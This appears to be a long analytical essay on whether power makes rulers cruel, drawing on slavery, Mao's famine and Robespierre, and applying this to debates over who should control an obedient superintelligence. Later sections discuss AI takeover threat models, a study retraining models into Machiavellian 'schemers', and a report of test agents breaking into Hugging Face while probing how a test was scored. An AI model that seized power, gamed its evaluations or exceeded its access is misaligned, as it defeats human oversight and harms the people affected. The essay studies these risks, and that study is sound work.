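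Fear mattered too. In 1829, the North Carolina Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man who had shot an enslaved woman named Lydia as she fled punishment. Judge Thomas Ruffin said that a master's power "must be absolute" for slaves to submit completely, though he felt the harshness of this rule. In Jamaica, where enslaved people greatly outnumbered whites, the overseer Thomas Thistlewood recorded having one slave defecate in another's mouth as a punishment for eating sugar cane. A whipping would also have frightened people, so his choice suggests he wanted to humiliate the man as well as deter others.

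Sexual abuse was widespread and is harder to classify. The men who committed it wanted pleasure, but not necessarily from the victim's suffering, a distinction that would have been little comfort to her. Many may have found it convenient not to think about what she felt.

### The famine under Mao

In 1958, Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialize China quickly and merge family farms into huge communes. Officials competed to report enormous harvests, and the state took grain based on those reports. The famine that followed lasted until about 1962. Bueno de Mesquita thinks Mao wanted to help the poor but had terrible ideas about how to do it.

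Error explains the beginning of the famine better than its continuation. In the summer of 1959, the defense minister, Peng Dehuai, criticized the policy. Mao removed him and began a campaign against people who shared his doubts, which made officials afraid to report hunger. According to the economists Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared (2015), the 1959 harvest was large enough to prevent mass starvation, and more people died in places that produced more food per head. They blame a rigid system that took too much grain from productive areas. James Kung and Shuo Chen (2011) found that provinces took more grain when their leaders were in line for promotion to full membership of the party's Central Committee, so officials' ambition also made the famine worse.

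At a meeting in March 1959, Mao said that it would be better to let half the people die so that the other half could eat their fill. The historian Frank Dikötter quotes this in *Mao's Great Famine* (2010) as evidence of callousness. Critics, including Anthony Garnaut, reply that Mao was using a metaphor for cutting the number of industrial projects. But China exported several million tons of grain in 1959, and Mao attacked a colleague who tried to warn him. Both facts point to callousness, whatever he meant by the remark.

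Most victims died of hunger and related illness, but party officials and militias also beat and tortured people to death for stealing food, hiding grain or working too slowly. Dikötter estimates that violence killed at least 2.5 million people, or 6 to 8 percent of the dead. In the Xinyang region, investigators reported more than a million deaths in 1960 and attributed about 67,000 to beatings.

The Chinese demographer Jiang Zhenghua estimated the total at about 17 million, the historian Cao Shuji at 32.5 million, the journalist Yang Jisheng at 36 million and Dikötter at 45 million or more. The economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda considers Dikötter's total too high because Dikötter assumes an implausibly low normal death rate. The table applies Dikötter's percentages to each total.

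| Estimate | Total deaths | Deaths by violence if 6% | Deaths by violence if 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang | 17 million | 1.0 million | 1.4 million |
| Cao | 32.5 million | 2.0 million | 2.6 million |
| Yang | 36 million | 2.2 million | 2.9 million |
| Dikötter | 45 million | 2.7 million | 3.6 million |

Dikötter's percentages come from reports on a limited number of places, where officials may have been unusually violent. But counting only beatings leaves out people whom officials deliberately starved. Communes controlled the food in their canteens, and some officials cut off anyone who was too weak to work or had angered them. A death certificate would have listed hunger as the cause. So we can't cleanly separate cruelty from error, but even by the lowest figure in the table, local officials and militias killed about a million people by hand. Some of the killers may have enjoyed it, while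 many were trying to meet a grain quota or avoid becoming victims themselves.

### Problems with learning from tyrants

People remember monstrous rulers better than dull ones. Anyone who lists a dozen absolute rulers from memory will probably include Nero and Ivan the Terrible, but few will think of a minor German duke with an uneventful reign. Accounts of the monsters may also be unfair. Suetonius wrote his lurid biography of Caligula about 80 years after the emperor's death, when no one had any reason to defend him. Other accounts may be too kind, because successful tyrants can censor their critics and burn their own papers, as Leopold did.

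Cruelty can also be useful to an insecure ruler. In 1979, Saddam Hussein had dozens of senior party members dragged out of a hall as alleged traitors, and had the event filmed. He may have enjoyed it, but the film also served as a warning to everyone else. Historians need cases where cruelty brought a ruler no advantage to identify sadism, such as torture that he kept secret or continued after all danger had passed.

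Such evidence is rare and often weak. At a private dinner in 1936, Stalin is supposed to have laughed until he cried while his bodyguard Karl Pauker imitated Grigory Zinoviev, a former ally, begging for his life before his execution. Stalin had no one there to intimidate except a few secret policemen, so the laughter would suggest real pleasure. But the story comes from Alexander Orlov, a Soviet defector who wasn't at the dinner.

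Rulers who fought for power also differ from those who inherited it. Stalin had defeated a series of rivals before he became a dictator, and a gentler man might have lost to them. His cruelty in office could therefore reflect selection, the habits he learned on the way up or the effects of power itself. He also had more enemies than someone whose right to rule nobody questioned. Laboratory work on insecure leaders gives some reason to think such threats affect how rulers behave.

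Finally, the same crisis can cause both dictatorship and mass killing. A government facing civil war may give one man emergency powers and also massacre villagers who support the rebels. It might have massacred them even if it had kept its parliament.

### Cleaner comparisons

Hereditary monarchies avoid some of these problems, because most heirs were born to power and didn't have to fight for it. Ottinger and Voigtländer (2025), in *History's Masters*, studied 339 European reigns between about 1000 and 1800 to test whether a ruler's mental ability affected how well the state did. Historians might call a king clever because his state did well, so Ottinger and Voigtländer compared rulers by how inbred they were, since royal families often married relatives. Inbreeding tends to lower mental ability, but royal families didn't know this, and much of it came from marriages several generations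 back, so it varied among heirs somewhat as if at random.

Carlos II of Spain, for instance, was as inbred as the child of a brother and sister. He began talking at four and walking at eight, and Spain declined under him. Across the whole sample, a ruler whose ability was one standard deviation higher added about 16 percent to the state's territory and 14 percent to its urban population. But ability made almost no difference where parliaments restrained the monarch.

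This is good evidence that a ruler's personal qualities matter much more when nobody can restrain the ruler. Cruelty seems likely to follow the same pattern, but Ottinger and Voigtländer didn't test that. Their ratings of ability came largely from a historian who had tried to leave out moral character. They also counted conquest as success, regardless of any harm to the conquered, although abler rulers fought fewer foreign wars. Everyone in the sample ruled, so the comparison can't show how power changed them. A better test would compare eldest sons who inherited a throne with younger brothers who didn't, but nobody appears to have done this for cruelty.

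The American political scientist R. J. Rummel adapted Acton's remark to sum up his findings about governments: "Power kills; absolute Power kills absolutely." In *Death by Government* (1994), he estimated that governments had killed about 169 million people between 1900 and 1987, not counting deaths in combat. He attributed about 138 million of these deaths to totalitarian governments, 29 million to authoritarian ones and 2 million to democracies.

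Many historians regard Rummel's totals as too high, because he often took the middle of a range of published estimates, some of them little more than guesses. The contrast between dictatorships and democracies is too large for overestimates to explain entirely. But Rummel later greatly increased his estimate of deaths in European colonies, partly after reading about the Congo, and several of the colonial powers were democracies at home. This still fits the rest of his argument, because democracy seems to protect mainly those who have a say in it, and people in the colonies couldn't vote and had little protection from the officials who ruled them.

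Later researchers took more account of war and political crisis. Barbara Harff (2003) studied 126 serious internal conflicts and collapses of government since 1955. Those under autocracies were about three and a half times as likely to lead to genocide or political mass murder as those under democracies. Earlier killings of this kind and an ideology that excluded some group from the community also increased the risk. Matthew Krain (1997) found that civil wars and violent changes of government predicted mass killing better than concentrated power did. These studies suggest that unchecked power makes mass killing easier but rarely causes it without a threat or an ideology. They provide little evidence about whether the killers were callous, vengeful or sadistic.

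Elections decided by a few votes are the closest thing to a random assignment of political power. The winners and losers should be similar people, so any later difference between them probably comes from holding office. *Effect of holding office on the behavior of politicians* (Enemark et al., 2016) compared narrow winners and losers in Zambia using games that measured reciprocity, the tendency to return what others do for them. Holding office made the politicians more reciprocal.

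This counts against the idea that power makes people indifferent to everyone else. But people can reciprocate without being kind. Enemark and colleagues point out that reciprocity supports bribery as well as honest bargaining, because someone who takes a bribe has to be trusted to deliver. The study also looked at elected officials with limited power, so it is better evidence about local politics than about tyranny.

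### Did power make Robespierre sadistic?

One claim in discussions of who should control obedient AI is that power has historically made people sadistic. One proponent cited Maximilien Robespierre, a leader of the French Revolution. He seems a good example because he began as a provincial lawyer with humane opinions. In May 1791, he urged France to abolish the death penalty. Three years later, he was the best-known member of the Committee of Public Safety, which governed France during the Terror. Courts across the country condemned about 17,000 people to death, and thousands more died in prison or without trial.

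The timing doesn't quite fit the claim that power made Robespierre cruel. He demanded the execution of Louis XVI in December 1792, more than seven months before he joined the Committee of Public Safety. By then France was at war, and he was convinced that traitors were everywhere. He already had influence, but he was still one deputy among hundreds. Even on the Committee, he shared power with eleven others and needed the support of the national assembly. When he lost that support in July 1794, his opponents arrested him and had him guillotined the next day.

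There is also no good evidence that Robespierre enjoyed the killing. He supported the recall of Jean-Baptiste Carrier, who had drowned thousands of prisoners in the river at Nantes. He backed a law in June 1794 that denied defendants a lawyer, after which the Paris court sent about 1,400 people to the guillotine in seven weeks. But he defended terror as swift justice that a virtuous republic needed to survive. Many of the stories that portray him as bloodthirsty come from former colleagues who had taken part in the Terror and wanted someone else to take the blame.

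Robespierre is better evidence that fear and moral certainty can make a principled man kill than that power makes people cruel. That is also alarming, and perhaps harder to guard against, because people look for cruelty in a leader more readily than for excessive virtue. Saltykova, Rom and some of the militiamen in Xinyang give the claim about power more support, because they may have been sadists. But no one recorded what they were like before they had power, so they might equally have been cruel before they had the chance to act on it. Also, most people with power like Saltykova's did not behave as she did.

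### Were the motives practical?

The opposite claim, that practical motives lay behind nearly all the suffering under rulers, fits the four cases better. Leopold wanted revenue, serf-owners wanted income, American planters wanted cotton, and most of the deaths under Mao came from a disastrous policy and officials' efforts to protect their careers. On this view, better-informed rulers who did not need anyone's labor or loyalty would have little reason to hurt people, although it is disputed whether history is any guide to such rulers.

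However, "nearly all" can leave out many people. Even on the lowest estimate for China, officials and militias beat or tortured about a million people to death. If only one in ten of those killers acted mainly for pleasure, and they killed as many people each as the others did, they would have killed about 100,000 people. Counting deaths also gives a quick shooting the same weight as weeks of torture, so it could understate how much of the suffering came from sadism.

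The claim also counts too much as practical. Thistlewood could have deterred theft in less degrading ways, and the sentries in the Congo could have killed their victim at once. They had practical reasons to punish people, but those reasons don't explain how they did it. So a ruler's demand for rubber or obedience may give his subordinates both the opportunity to be cruel and an excuse for it.

The murder of about six million Jews by Nazi Germany and its allies is the hardest case for the claim. The Nazi leaders saw killing Jews as an end worth pursuing even if it did some harm to the war effort. In the spring and summer of 1944, when Germany was losing the war and badly needed workers, they deported more than 400,000 Jews from Hungary, most of them to Auschwitz, where the SS murdered the majority on arrival. Some perpetrators did profit by stealing property, and historians have shown that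 food shortages influenced the timing of some massacres. But while a richer and more secure Hitler would have had less need of stolen property, he would have seen just as much reason to continue the killing.

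## The debate over one person commanding an obedient superintelligence

Kings and slaveholders depended on other people's labor and loyalty. Someone who commanded an obedient superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human at nearly all mental work, might need neither. In 2026, Seth Herd and a pseudonymous author called cousin_it, both writers on an online forum about AI risk, debated how dangerous such a ruler would be. They exchanged private drafts for about a month, each revising his statement to answer the other's, and published the results after about ten rounds, still in disagreement.

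Herd and cousin_it would both prefer that nobody built superintelligence, at least for now, or that engineers built value-aligned AI, which acts on good values of its own and would refuse to serve a tyrant. But they think the first very powerful AI may well be obedient. In that case, Herd would rather one person controlled it than everybody, while cousin_it would rather spread it widely.

### Herd's case for secure power

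In the longer essay that grew out of the debate, *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Herd accepts that power and abuse have usually gone together, but blames the abuse on the struggle for power. A king who lost his throne might expect his enemies to kill him and torture his family, and his advisers often lied to please him. An obedient superintelligence would protect its controller from every rival and tell him the truth whenever he asked. Herd thinks most people wish others more good than harm, and that if they were this safe they would behave better and gradually become better people.

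The experiments only partly support the idea that leaders with nothing to fear treat people better. In Maner and Mead's experiments, domineering leaders stopped undermining talented colleagues when their own positions were secure. But the leaders in Bendahan's experiments had nothing to fear, and many still took their followers' money. Saltykova also had no rivals to fear when she killed her maids.

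Herd argues that, unlike the greedy leaders, a ruler with superintelligence would have nothing to gain by taking from anyone, and that generosity would cost him almost nothing. To illustrate, suppose the ruler values each doubling of his own wealth equally, and values a doubling of everyone else's wealth at a fraction w of that. With total resources R, he will keep the amount c that maximizes ln(c) + w × ln(R − c), which leaves others a share of w/(1 + w). If w is 0.01, they get about 1 percent. If AI made the world economy a thousand times larger, that 1 percent would be ten times everything the world produces today.

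So people could become very rich under a ruler who barely cared about them. But if the ruler didn't care about them at all (w = 0), they would get nothing, and if w were negative, the ruler would want them to be worse off. Herd's optimism therefore depends on nearly everyone who might take control having at least a little goodwill. cousin_it doubted that people have enough goodwill, since rich societies could easily prevent much of their homelessness and don't. Using Russian serfdom as an example, Herd argues that most owners mistreated serfs because kindness would have cost them money, although he says he knows the period only from asking AI models about it.

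One commenter on the essay summed up its argument as "the real dictatorship has never been tried". The commenter argued that good and evil people differ in how they behave when hurting someone would bring them a small benefit, and that Herd had only shown that powerful people fail this test. Herd replied that people with weak principles usually still have more empathy than sadism, and that profit would no longer matter. This reply addresses greed better than lust, because wealth doesn't remove sexual desire, and sexual abuse was widespread under slavery. Herd thinks a ruler who wasn't very sadistic would prefer partners who liked and respected him, but many slaveholders evidently abused people who did neither.

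Herd also expects an honest AI adviser to prevent mistakes. He cites a Soviet regional official who promised Khrushchev he would triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production for years. A superintelligence would have seen through the promise. A ruler who preferred flattery would have to ask for it, and Herd thinks he would find it hard to forget having asked. However, rulers have received honest warnings before. Mao received one from Peng Dehuai in 1959 and dismissed him for it.

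Herd gives a 90 to 99 percent chance that one person's rule would turn out well in the long run. He puts the risk of a truly horrible ruler at 1 to 10 percent for the people most likely to gain control, but stresses that he is very unsure. In the earlier illustration with strong selection, about 5 or 17 percent of controllers were sadists, depending on how common sadism is. Herd also worries that decent rulers could make lasting moral mistakes, such as refusing to accept that a conscious AI could suffer.

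### cousin_it's case against overlords

Herd thinks history is a poor guide to secure power, but cousin_it thinks history shows that rulers treat people worse as the gap in power widens. His main example is Leopold II, who treated people worse in the Congo than in Belgium, although the need for rubber workers explains much of that difference. Bendahan's experiments offer some support, since leaders with more power took more for themselves, but those leaders also had more to gain.

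cousin_it worries more about a ruler with superintelligence because he wouldn't need workers. The early United States didn't need Native Americans' labor, and it took their land. Even a ruler with resources to spare might not spend them on us, because he could create creatures he liked better or keep a few favorite people and discard the rest.

Forum readers had debated the same possibility a year earlier, in the comments on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. One predicted that AI companions could be funnier, kinder and more attractive than any human, which would give an uncaring dictator a reason to replace people. Another replied that most human desires beyond the physical ones are about other people, and that an AI wouldn't satisfy them. If so, a ruler would have a reason to keep people alive, but the second reader acknowledged that he might want either their love or "everyone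 cowering in fear".

cousin_it doesn't expect the AI to restrain its owner either, because rulers choose advisers who agree with them. He cites the US government's demand that Anthropic let it use the Claude models without restrictions. A ruler whose AI always agreed with him could lose touch with reality and come to see other people as less important, or even less real. Herd concedes in a footnote that a ruler might tell his AI to flatter him. Experiments by Lamprinakos and colleagues suggest another danger, since power seemed to make people more confident in whatever they had just been thinking.

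cousin_it also worries about well-meaning rulers, who could impose an ideology or a religion on everyone. Robespierre is a good example of the harm a man can do when he is sure of his own virtue. One commenter said sarcastically that a world run by good people would have no torture, only "incentives" for bad people to improve.

### Comfort and admiration

Herd expects a ruler to reflect for decades or centuries, perhaps with his AI's help, and eventually to choose something good. He argues that few people could hold a grudge for that long. Another commenter objected that people often improve themselves because something in their lives has gone wrong, and that a ruler whose AI could supply endless entertainment might never feel the need. The commenter compared him to a three-year-old who gets everything he asks for and never has to grow up.

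The same commenter noticed that Herd's argument seems to assume a small, constant chance each day that the ruler will ask for help in becoming wiser. If that chance were 1 in 10,000, he would have about a 97 percent chance of asking within a century. But he might ask for something else first, such as a change to his mind that permanently removed his doubts. If he were twice as likely on any given day to ask for that change as for wisdom, it would come first in two cases out of three, no matter how long he lived. A long life therefore helps only if good changes are more likely than bad ones that he can't undo.

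One reader pointed out that many people who face little physical danger today still worry about their reputations, so even a physically safe dictator might try to control culture to stay admired. Herd agreed that this was a real concern but thought it could benefit people, since the easiest way to be popular is to give people what they want. He added that a ruler could instead have his AI make everyone think highly of him, which he said need not be very harmful in itself. Many people would find that alarming, because they could no longer object to anything the ruler did.

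The experiments on power without respect give some support to the worry about admiration. A ruler who expected worship might take ordinary politeness as an insult.

### Is a human takeover worse than an AI takeover?

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, published by Forethought in January 2025, Tom Davidson questioned whether human control is the safe alternative to an AI takeover, as people who fear one often assume. He argued that current AI models are more patient, honest and selfless than most people. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, whereas companies train AI to be helpful and can watch its behavior far more closely than a society can watch its members.

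But he also pointed out that a person or AI who took over the world would not be a random one, so we have to compare the people who would seize power with the AIs that would. Both are probably worse than average, and how much worse depends partly on how widely values vary. The table illustrates this with values scored so that the average person gets 0, on the assumption that anyone below −1 would seize power if they could. For AIs, the standard deviation represents our uncertainty about what values they will have.

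| | Average score | Standard deviation | Share who would seize power | Average score of those who would |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 1 | 16% | −1.5 |
| AIs with very uncertain values | +1 | 2 | 16% | −2.1 |
| AIs with more predictable values | +1 | 1 | 2% | −1.4 |

In the second row, the average AI is nicer than the average person, but the AIs that take over are worse than the people who do. Davidson thinks this effect is real but weaker than the table suggests, because an AI might seize power when its training to accept human control had failed, even if its training to care about people had partly worked. A person who seizes power is more likely to have dark traits, and Davidson thinks sadism and revenge are much more likely in people than in AIs. But he accepts that a ruler who had everything he wanted would have less reason to harm anyone. He leaned toward thinking AI takeover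 was less bad than human takeover.

Some readers disagreed with the argument's conclusion. One reader of the forum version concluded that human takeover would be better on average, though with much uncertainty. Another argued that an AI that seized power would have unpredictable goals, many of which would involve killing everyone, while hardly any competent person wants human extinction. A third replied that we don't know what people would do with that much power, because nobody has had it. In a separate exchange, *A question I was thinking about the other evening*, a commenter guessed that AI would be more likely than powerful people to kill us all but would otherwise probably give us a nice future, while powerful people would be too comfortable with a paradise for the king alone.

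### Are AIs nicer than people?

Davidson's conclusion depends heavily on AIs being nicer, and he warned that they might not stay that way. Training an AI to complete long tasks rewards it for success more than for kindness. Companies have since relied much more on this sort of training, as several of his readers predicted.

In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested how easily a model's niceness can be reversed. They took seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, all older than today's best, and trained copies of them to answer personality questionnaires as an extremely narcissistic, psychopathic or Machiavellian person would. The Machiavellianism set had only 36 questions. They then gave the models different questionnaires and moral dilemmas.

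| | Unmodified models | After Machiavellian training |
|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism (out of 5) | 2.73 | 4.22 |
| Psychopathy (out of 5) | 2.16 | 3.86 |
| Approved of harm that had no moral justification | 22% | 54% |
| Rejection of pleasure in others' pain (out of 5) | 4.64 | 2.39 |

The last row is the closest to sadism. The unmodified models firmly rejected statements about enjoying others' pain, while the retrained ones accepted them much more. But a model that gives a sadist's answers doesn't necessarily feel anything, and the questionnaires don't show whether it would try to hurt someone. Lulla and colleagues also produced these traits on purpose, so their study doesn't show that ordinary training would produce them. When they trained models on the opposite answers, dark traits fell below their original level.

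AIs may well be nicer than people, but their niceness is easy to remove. Training on 36 questions was enough to turn models into schemers, which wouldn't work on a kind person. This matters even if AI never seizes power, because a tyrant who could retrain an AI could remove its scruples. Even the unmodified models lied about a third of the time in a game where lying earned them more points at another player's expense.

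Recent events also count against assuming that AIs will behave well. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that hundreds of OpenAI's test agents went rogue in July 2026. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that OpenAI then paused some of its development. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to find out how a test was scored. This behavior looks like indifference to rules and other people's property, which is closer to callousness than cruelty. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep advancing at full speed for much longer.

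### Who would win control?

The philosopher William MacAskill has given three reasons to expect a global dictator to be bad for the future. First, the struggle to become one favors people with dark traits such as manipulativeness and sadism. Second, concentrated power removes some of the ways societies make moral progress, such as people having to defend their views in public. Third, a dictator has nobody to trade with. MacAskill doubts that most people will ever agree on the best moral views, but people who disagree can still make deals. Someone who wants to preserve wild forests on Earth and someone who wants to settle distant planets could each get most of what they want, but if either ruled alone, the other might get nothing.

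A forum commenter questioned all three. Seizing power with AI, in the commenter's view, might require less scheming and desire to dominate than earlier seizures did, and more technical foresight and understanding of the stakes. If so, the winner needn't have worse values than the average person. AI-generated persuasion could ruin public debate even if power stayed divided, while a wise dictator could set up new ways of testing his own beliefs. The commenter also thought competition might distract people from larger opportunities for cooperation.

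The argument about foresight is reasonable, but a takeover with AI would probably begin with someone who already ran a leading company or a government. Herd thinks control will probably fall to whoever is president of the United States at the time. Presidents and chief executives rose through ordinary politics and business, so any selection for ruthlessness would already have happened. Studies of dark traits in leaders differ on how strong that selection is.

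### What to build and who should control it

Whether an obedient AI does good or harm depends on the person who gives it orders. Barak (2025), in *Machines of Faithful Obedience*, is optimistic that engineers can make even superintelligent systems follow instructions and report honestly on what they do. But he fears that governments would then lose the safeguard of employees who disobey. He mentions Edward Snowden, who revealed mass surveillance by the US government, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false. Many less famous people have also failed to carry out harmful orders. Saltykova's servants, for example, lost their nerve when she sent them to blow up her former lover, whereas an obedient AI would have obeyed her.

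Barak suggests keeping people involved in important decisions and requiring AI used by governments to put the constitution and other laws above the orders it receives. The public could also request records of what officials had told it to do. These measures would make secret abuses harder, but they depend on good laws that nobody can rewrite alone. In 1767, Russia banned serfs from petitioning against their owners, and a law-abiding AI there would have reported those who did.

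Both sides in the debate prefer value-aligned AI because it would address the problem more directly, by refusing to torture anyone no matter who gave the order or what the law allowed. But if engineers got its values slightly wrong, it might also refuse to let anyone correct them. Pachocki's warning suggests that companies can't yet be confident of getting its values right. Companies would also have to stop a future ruler from retraining it, which Lulla's results suggest could otherwise be done quickly.

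Under shared control, several people would have to agree before an obedient AI did anything important. Herd thinks a small, cooperative group would be safer than one ruler, because its members' combined wishes would usually outweigh a single sadist's. The rules would need to prevent deals, though, or four members of a five-person group might let the fifth hurt people in return for his support. A larger body would be harder to corrupt. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. Such an assembly would still need some way to enforce its decisions against whoever controlled the computers.

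cousin_it favors giving many people their own powerful AI instead. He notes that famines killed millions in India under British rule but nothing similar has happened since independence. Independence alone can't explain this, because China was independent when famine struck in 1959. But Indian governments also had to face voters and newspapers, which fits his broader point that people do better when they have some power over those who rule them. If someone misuses their AI, he expects other people's AIs to protect us, for instance by curing a virus made in a basement.

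Herd objects that defenders would have to win against every kind of attack, including ones nobody has invented yet. If there were ten kinds and defenders had a 90 percent chance of being able to stop each one, they would have about a 35 percent chance of being able to stop them all. Preventing attacks might require watching everybody, and whoever ran the surveillance would have the concentrated power that distribution was supposed to avoid. A powerful AI could also design an even more powerful one, so people who started with equal power might not stay equal. Yet Herd supports wide access to models that can't threaten civilization, and cousin_it hopes small AIs will help people resist power on a small scale. They disagree mainly about when wide access becomes too dangerous.

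One commenter suggested a compromise that would keep today's arrangement, in which most people can use advanced AI but can't use it to build nuclear weapons, while choosing the restrictions more democratically and making it much harder for a company, a hacker or a head of state to take control. That would preserve most of the benefits of wide access, but only if the safeguards against a takeover worked.

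### The dispute among AI companies in November 2026

AI executives have begun to argue in public about who should be in charge. Mills reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (November 25, 2026) that many people at Anthropic think humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that once a machine is clearly safer, refusing to let it drive is irrational. Mills also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said that society should turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, though he had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse choices.

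Executives at other companies had publicly supported human control without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, rejected any "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. OpenAI's Dean Ball had described a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will take over running institutions. According to The Harvard Crimson, he said in a Harvard lecture, which he adapted as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), that people accepted this because they thought it was inevitable, not because they agreed it was good.

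Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and compared the case for rule by AI to older arguments for autocracy, which claimed that efficiency justified giving up self-determination. He opposed letting AI govern but had mixed views about letting it complete whole tasks, such as designing a cancer drug. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Axios stood by its story.

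The stated positions in this debate are closer than they seem. In *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, Constantin (2026) reports that Amodei called handing government to AI "a terrible idea", and Castro reports that Altman had used the same words earlier that month about a gradual handover. But "human control" doesn't specify which humans, so it would include a dictator commanding an obedient superintelligence and exclude a value-aligned AI that refused his orders. Amodei's insistence on democratic processes does rule out the dictator, but the journalist Garrison Lovely doubts that the companies live up to it. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026), he objects that no one voted for the technology they are racing to build.

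## Would such an autocracy be worse than extinction?

Early in 2026, the forum that hosted Herd and cousin_it's debate published *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude’s Constitution*, a critique of the document Anthropic uses to shape its AI's character. The writer wanted Anthropic to put more emphasis on Claude accepting human control. In the comments, one reader worried about which humans would have that control, and ranked five possible futures from best to worst:

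1. People share power fairly equally.
2. Moral AIs control a decent part of the future.
3. Governments, companies and rich individuals use obedient AI to own the future, and most people do badly.
4. An AI accident kills everyone.
5. There is suffering on an astronomical scale. (Researchers call a risk of this an s-risk.)

This reader expected rule by people with obedient AI to be bad, but better than extinction. Another reader replied that such rule is "by-default an S-risk" because power makes people sadistic, which would move it from third place to last in the ranking. In a separate thread, someone else preferred an ordinary risk of extinction to obedient AI for the same reason, but would be "thrilled to be argued out of this".

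The argument has three steps: power makes rulers sadistic, or helps sadists become rulers; technology then lets one ruler cause far more suffering than any past tyrant could, for much longer; and nobody can remove him.

The evidence for the first step is weak, and the reply's only example was Robespierre, who doesn't seem to have enjoyed the killing. Buhler (2025), in *Sadism and s-risks from first principles*, thinks that by default anyone is very unlikely to ever create astronomical suffering out of sadism. But the argument can hold even if such suffering isn't the default, because a small chance of a bad enough outcome might still make autocracy worse than extinction.

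Another argument in the reply is that regimes are often crueler than their practical goals require. That is true of the Congo and Xinyang, but much of the extra cruelty there came from sentries and militiamen. Obedient AI would replace such people, so a ruler who was merely indifferent might cause less gratuitous cruelty than Leopold did. A sadistic ruler, however, would no longer have to worry that his men might refuse.

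### How much suffering could one ruler cause?

Torture has always been limited because victims die or pass out and torturers get tired. The second reader expected future technology to allow suffering far worse and longer than today's torture, and to make it look less messy. The appearance matters because disgust probably restrains some people who have no moral objection. The reader also noted that rulers now kill their enemies because it is an easy way to end a threat. A ruler with nothing to fear might find killing them "boring or unsatisfying" and keep them alive.

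The number of victims could also grow enormously if AI systems can suffer, though nobody knows whether they can. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a guide from the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, describes a "digital totalitarianism" in which a state denies such systems any protection and uses them in ways that make them suffer. Rulers could do this without being sadistic, just as farmers keep billions of hens in cages though few enjoy the hens' pain.

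A ruler who tortures people for pleasure may not want astronomical numbers of victims, because he can watch only a few at a time. But the desire to make people suffer because they supposedly deserve it, which Buhler also counts as sadism, has no such limit. A ruler who believed that all heretics should suffer forever could order it without ever watching. So the largest amounts of deliberate suffering seem more likely to come from hatred or a belief in punishment than from the kind of enjoyment Buckels and colleagues measured with their coffee grinder.

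### How long could the regime last?

The economist Bryan Caplan asks in *What the Future Holds* whether the worst regimes of the twentieth century were short-lived by nature or by accident. If by nature, he thinks totalitarianism probably doesn't count as a global catastrophic risk. Hitler's regime lasted less than 13 years, until foreign armies defeated it. Stalin's death did a great deal to end the terror in the Soviet Union, which killed far fewer of its own people afterward, and Mao's death did the same in China, where the regime relaxed.

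80,000 Hours lists three forces that have brought such regimes down: foreign enemies, resistance at home and succession problems. AI might weaken all of them. It could give one state an overwhelming military lead, and it could find dissidents before they organized. It could also keep enforcing a cruel dictator's orders after his death, with many copies and error-correcting software to stop its goals from drifting.

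Elections might not help either. According to *Terrified Comments*, elections used to be a rough substitute for fighting a civil war to find out who would win. Once ordinary people have no military value, their votes count only if whoever controls the AI wants them to.

The available estimates are rough guesses. 80,000 Hours puts the chance that technology will make permanent rule possible at 25 percent, the chance that someone will then attempt it at 25 percent, and the chance that the attempt will succeed at 5 percent. Multiplying these gives about 0.3 percent over roughly the next century. Caplan gives a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. He lowers this to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and raises it to 25 percent if only one is left. He apparently thinks it matters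 enormously whether there are other countries that people could defect to or that could invade.

These figures are estimates of how likely a permanent dictatorship is. To decide whether one would be worse than extinction, we have to suppose it has happened and ask what it would be like.

### The comparison as a formula

Count extinction as 0. Let b be the chance that the autocracy produces a horrific future with a value of −K, and let v be its average value otherwise. Its expected value is then (1 − b)v − bK, so it is worse than extinction when

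bK > (1 − b)v.

Herd gives a range of 1 to 10 percent for a truly horrible ruler. If b is 1 percent, K must be more than 99 times v, and if b is 10 percent, K must be more than 9 times v.

Suppose the same number of people would live for the same length of time in either future. At b = 1 percent, autocracy is worse than extinction if an hour of the horrific future outweighs 99 hours, or about four days, of the other future. Many people would refuse an hour of severe torture in exchange for four extra days of happy life. At b = 10 percent, they would get only nine extra hours, and even fewer people would accept.

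But the numbers of people would probably differ. Suppose a decent ruler would let 10 billion people live well, while a sadist would torture a million and give everyone else lives of neutral value. The first future would have 10,000 happy people for each victim in the second. At b = 1 percent, an hour of torture would have to outweigh 990,000 good hours, or about 113 years. Some people would still say it does, but far fewer. So the answer depends a lot on whether a cruel ruler would hurt only his enemies or everyone.

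The result also depends on v. In the table, a value of 1 means an excellent future for everyone, and each cell shows how large K must be for autocracy to be worse than extinction.

| Chance of a horrific future (b) | v = 1 | v = 0.1 | v = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | 99.9 | 9.99 |
| 1% | 99 | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

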